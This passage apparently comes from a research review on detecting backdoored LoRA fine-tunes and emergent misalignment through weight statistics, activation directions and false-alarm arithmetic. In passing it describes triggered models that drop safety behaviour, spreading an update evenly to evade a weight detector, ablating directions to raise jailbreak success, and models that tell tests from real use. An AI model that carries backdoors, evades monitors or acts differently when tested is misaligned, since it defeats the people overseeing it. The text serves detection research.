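The threshold also changed with the adapter's rank, a setting that its creator chooses. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. A behavioural test that tried various prefixes and counted the errors worked on all three base models with the same threshold, but it did poorly on a different trigger when none of its prefixes resembled it. A reliable weight statistic would be most useful in such cases, but Lelle reports only behavioural tests for the adapters with that trigger.

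Combining several statistics gives a better result. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five numbers for each of four attention matrices in an adapter. One was the entropy of the update's singular values, which is the logarithm of the update's effective rank. They trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on 50 new adapters of each kind, and they got the same result with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

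The size of the update was among the weakest of the five statistics when used alone, although it had worked best in Lelle's smaller Qwen model. Entropy had an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.82. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model family, and the best single statistic differed between families. The test adapters contained the same two types of trigger as the training adapters, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the detector would catch new kinds of attack. The researchers assume that attackers don't know about the detector, and suggest that one who did could spread the update more evenly.

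Results on other backdoor tests have varied too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives one weight-analysis method an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers but only 0.51 on object detectors. The report also says that reordering a network's hidden units adds noise to this kind of analysis.

### Directions contain information that summaries discard

Weight differences can be much more useful when researchers keep the directions of the changes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start with the singular value decomposition of an update,

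$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the update changes the matrix's output. The method takes the 20 strongest directions from the attention output and the MLP down projection in every layer. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary prompts and records how closely the model's activations align with each direction. It flags any new prompt whose alignment with a direction falls outside the range seen so far.

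The false alarm rate falls as the system processes more prompts. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the $n$th has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 500,000 prompts the rate is at most about 0.5%.

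Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that dropped their safety rules when a prompt contained a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with under 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were also common in ordinary prompts. The method also flagged 36% to 95% of responses about topics that other models had been trained to forget.

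The directions can also be used to change what a model does. Attacks on one model trained to resist harmful requests succeeded 9.6% of the time. Removing some directions from its activations and adding a short prefix raised the success rate to 82%. The directions therefore play a part in the model's resistance, and the same technique could help an attacker.

None of this validates effective rank or alpha, because both discard the directions. Suppose adding an update $\Delta W$ makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting it would, to a first approximation, push the model's behaviour in the opposite direction. But $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ have the same size, change variance and singular values, so a statistic based only on those quantities can't distinguish the dangerous update from the safe one.

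The method also requires running the model. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an audit can't find a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. When they used directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Studies of emergent misalignment have also relied mostly on directions and activations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines a Qwen model with 32 billion weights after fine-tuning on insecure code. With LoRA, the weight update was concentrated along a direction already associated with misaligned behaviour, at 3.7 times the rate expected by chance. The weights moved less along this direction as the adapter's rank increased, and least when the researchers trained all the weights.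 The sign of the movement also depended on which of two probes they used to define the direction, so even this more specific measure isn't easy to interpret.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, ran the test questions through the original models before narrow, harmful fine-tuning and used the activations to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward. The activations gave some information about which questions would get misaligned answers, without any measurement of how the weights changed.

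Effective rank looks like a poor candidate for detecting emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, uses a set-up from earlier research in which a single rank-1 adapter can cause it. That adapter's update has an effective rank of exactly 1 whether the training data is harmful or harmless.

The change in effective rank could also be tiny. If all the singular values of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix equal 1, a rank-1 update that doubles one of them lowers the effective rank only from 1,000 to about 999.6. Real matrices have less even spectra, but a modest rank-1 update would still leave most of their singular values nearly unchanged. By the standard of Zou and colleagues, a model updated this way would look spectrally inert even if it had become broadly misaligned.

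Rank measures also need a comparison with noise, because a real update can score almost as high as random weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measures rank by counting the singular values above 1% of the largest. A real fine-tuning update reached 97% of full rank, while the difference between two random sets of starting weights reached 99.6%. The paper mentions earlier attempts to find traces of alignment training in the ranks of updates and weights, but finding such a trace would not show that rank can predict whether a model will behave safely.

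A search of papers available by early December 2026 found no test of delta effective rank against any of these safety outcomes, and no test of alpha, effective rank or change variance against cheating or compliance with harmful requests. The search may have missed some studies. Such tests are feasible. *An Emergent Mirage* describes saving a checkpoint every five training steps, so researchers could compute delta effective rank throughout a similar run and see whether it changes before the misbehaviour appears.

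### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a weight statistic catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of sound models. Among 10,000 models, these would be the results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
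| All models | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. The statistic would still be useful for deciding which models to examine first, since a flagged model is 15 times as likely as an average one to have a backdoor. But rejecting every flagged model would discard more than five models without a backdoor for each one that has one.

The published experiments are too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough. Lelle set the threshold for the smaller Qwen model at the highest score among four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above that threshold. If 20% of clean adapters raised an alarm and 1 in 100 of all adapters had a backdoor, only about 5% of alarms would be real, even if the statistic detected every backdoor.

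Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each model family. At 95% confidence, the true false alarm rate for any one family could still be as high as about 6%. In the example above, the rate would have to be below about 0.9% for half of all alarms to be real. Demonstrating that would take about 330 clean adapters without a false alarm, and they would have to resemble the adapters that people share.

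False alarms are a bigger problem when monitoring individual prompts, because triggers may be much rarer than faulty models. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a monitor that catches every trigger and has a false alarm rate of 0.5% will raise about 50 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Someone then has to check the flagged prompts or models by other means. If that check is a behavioural test, a faulty model that distinguishes the test from ordinary use may still pass.
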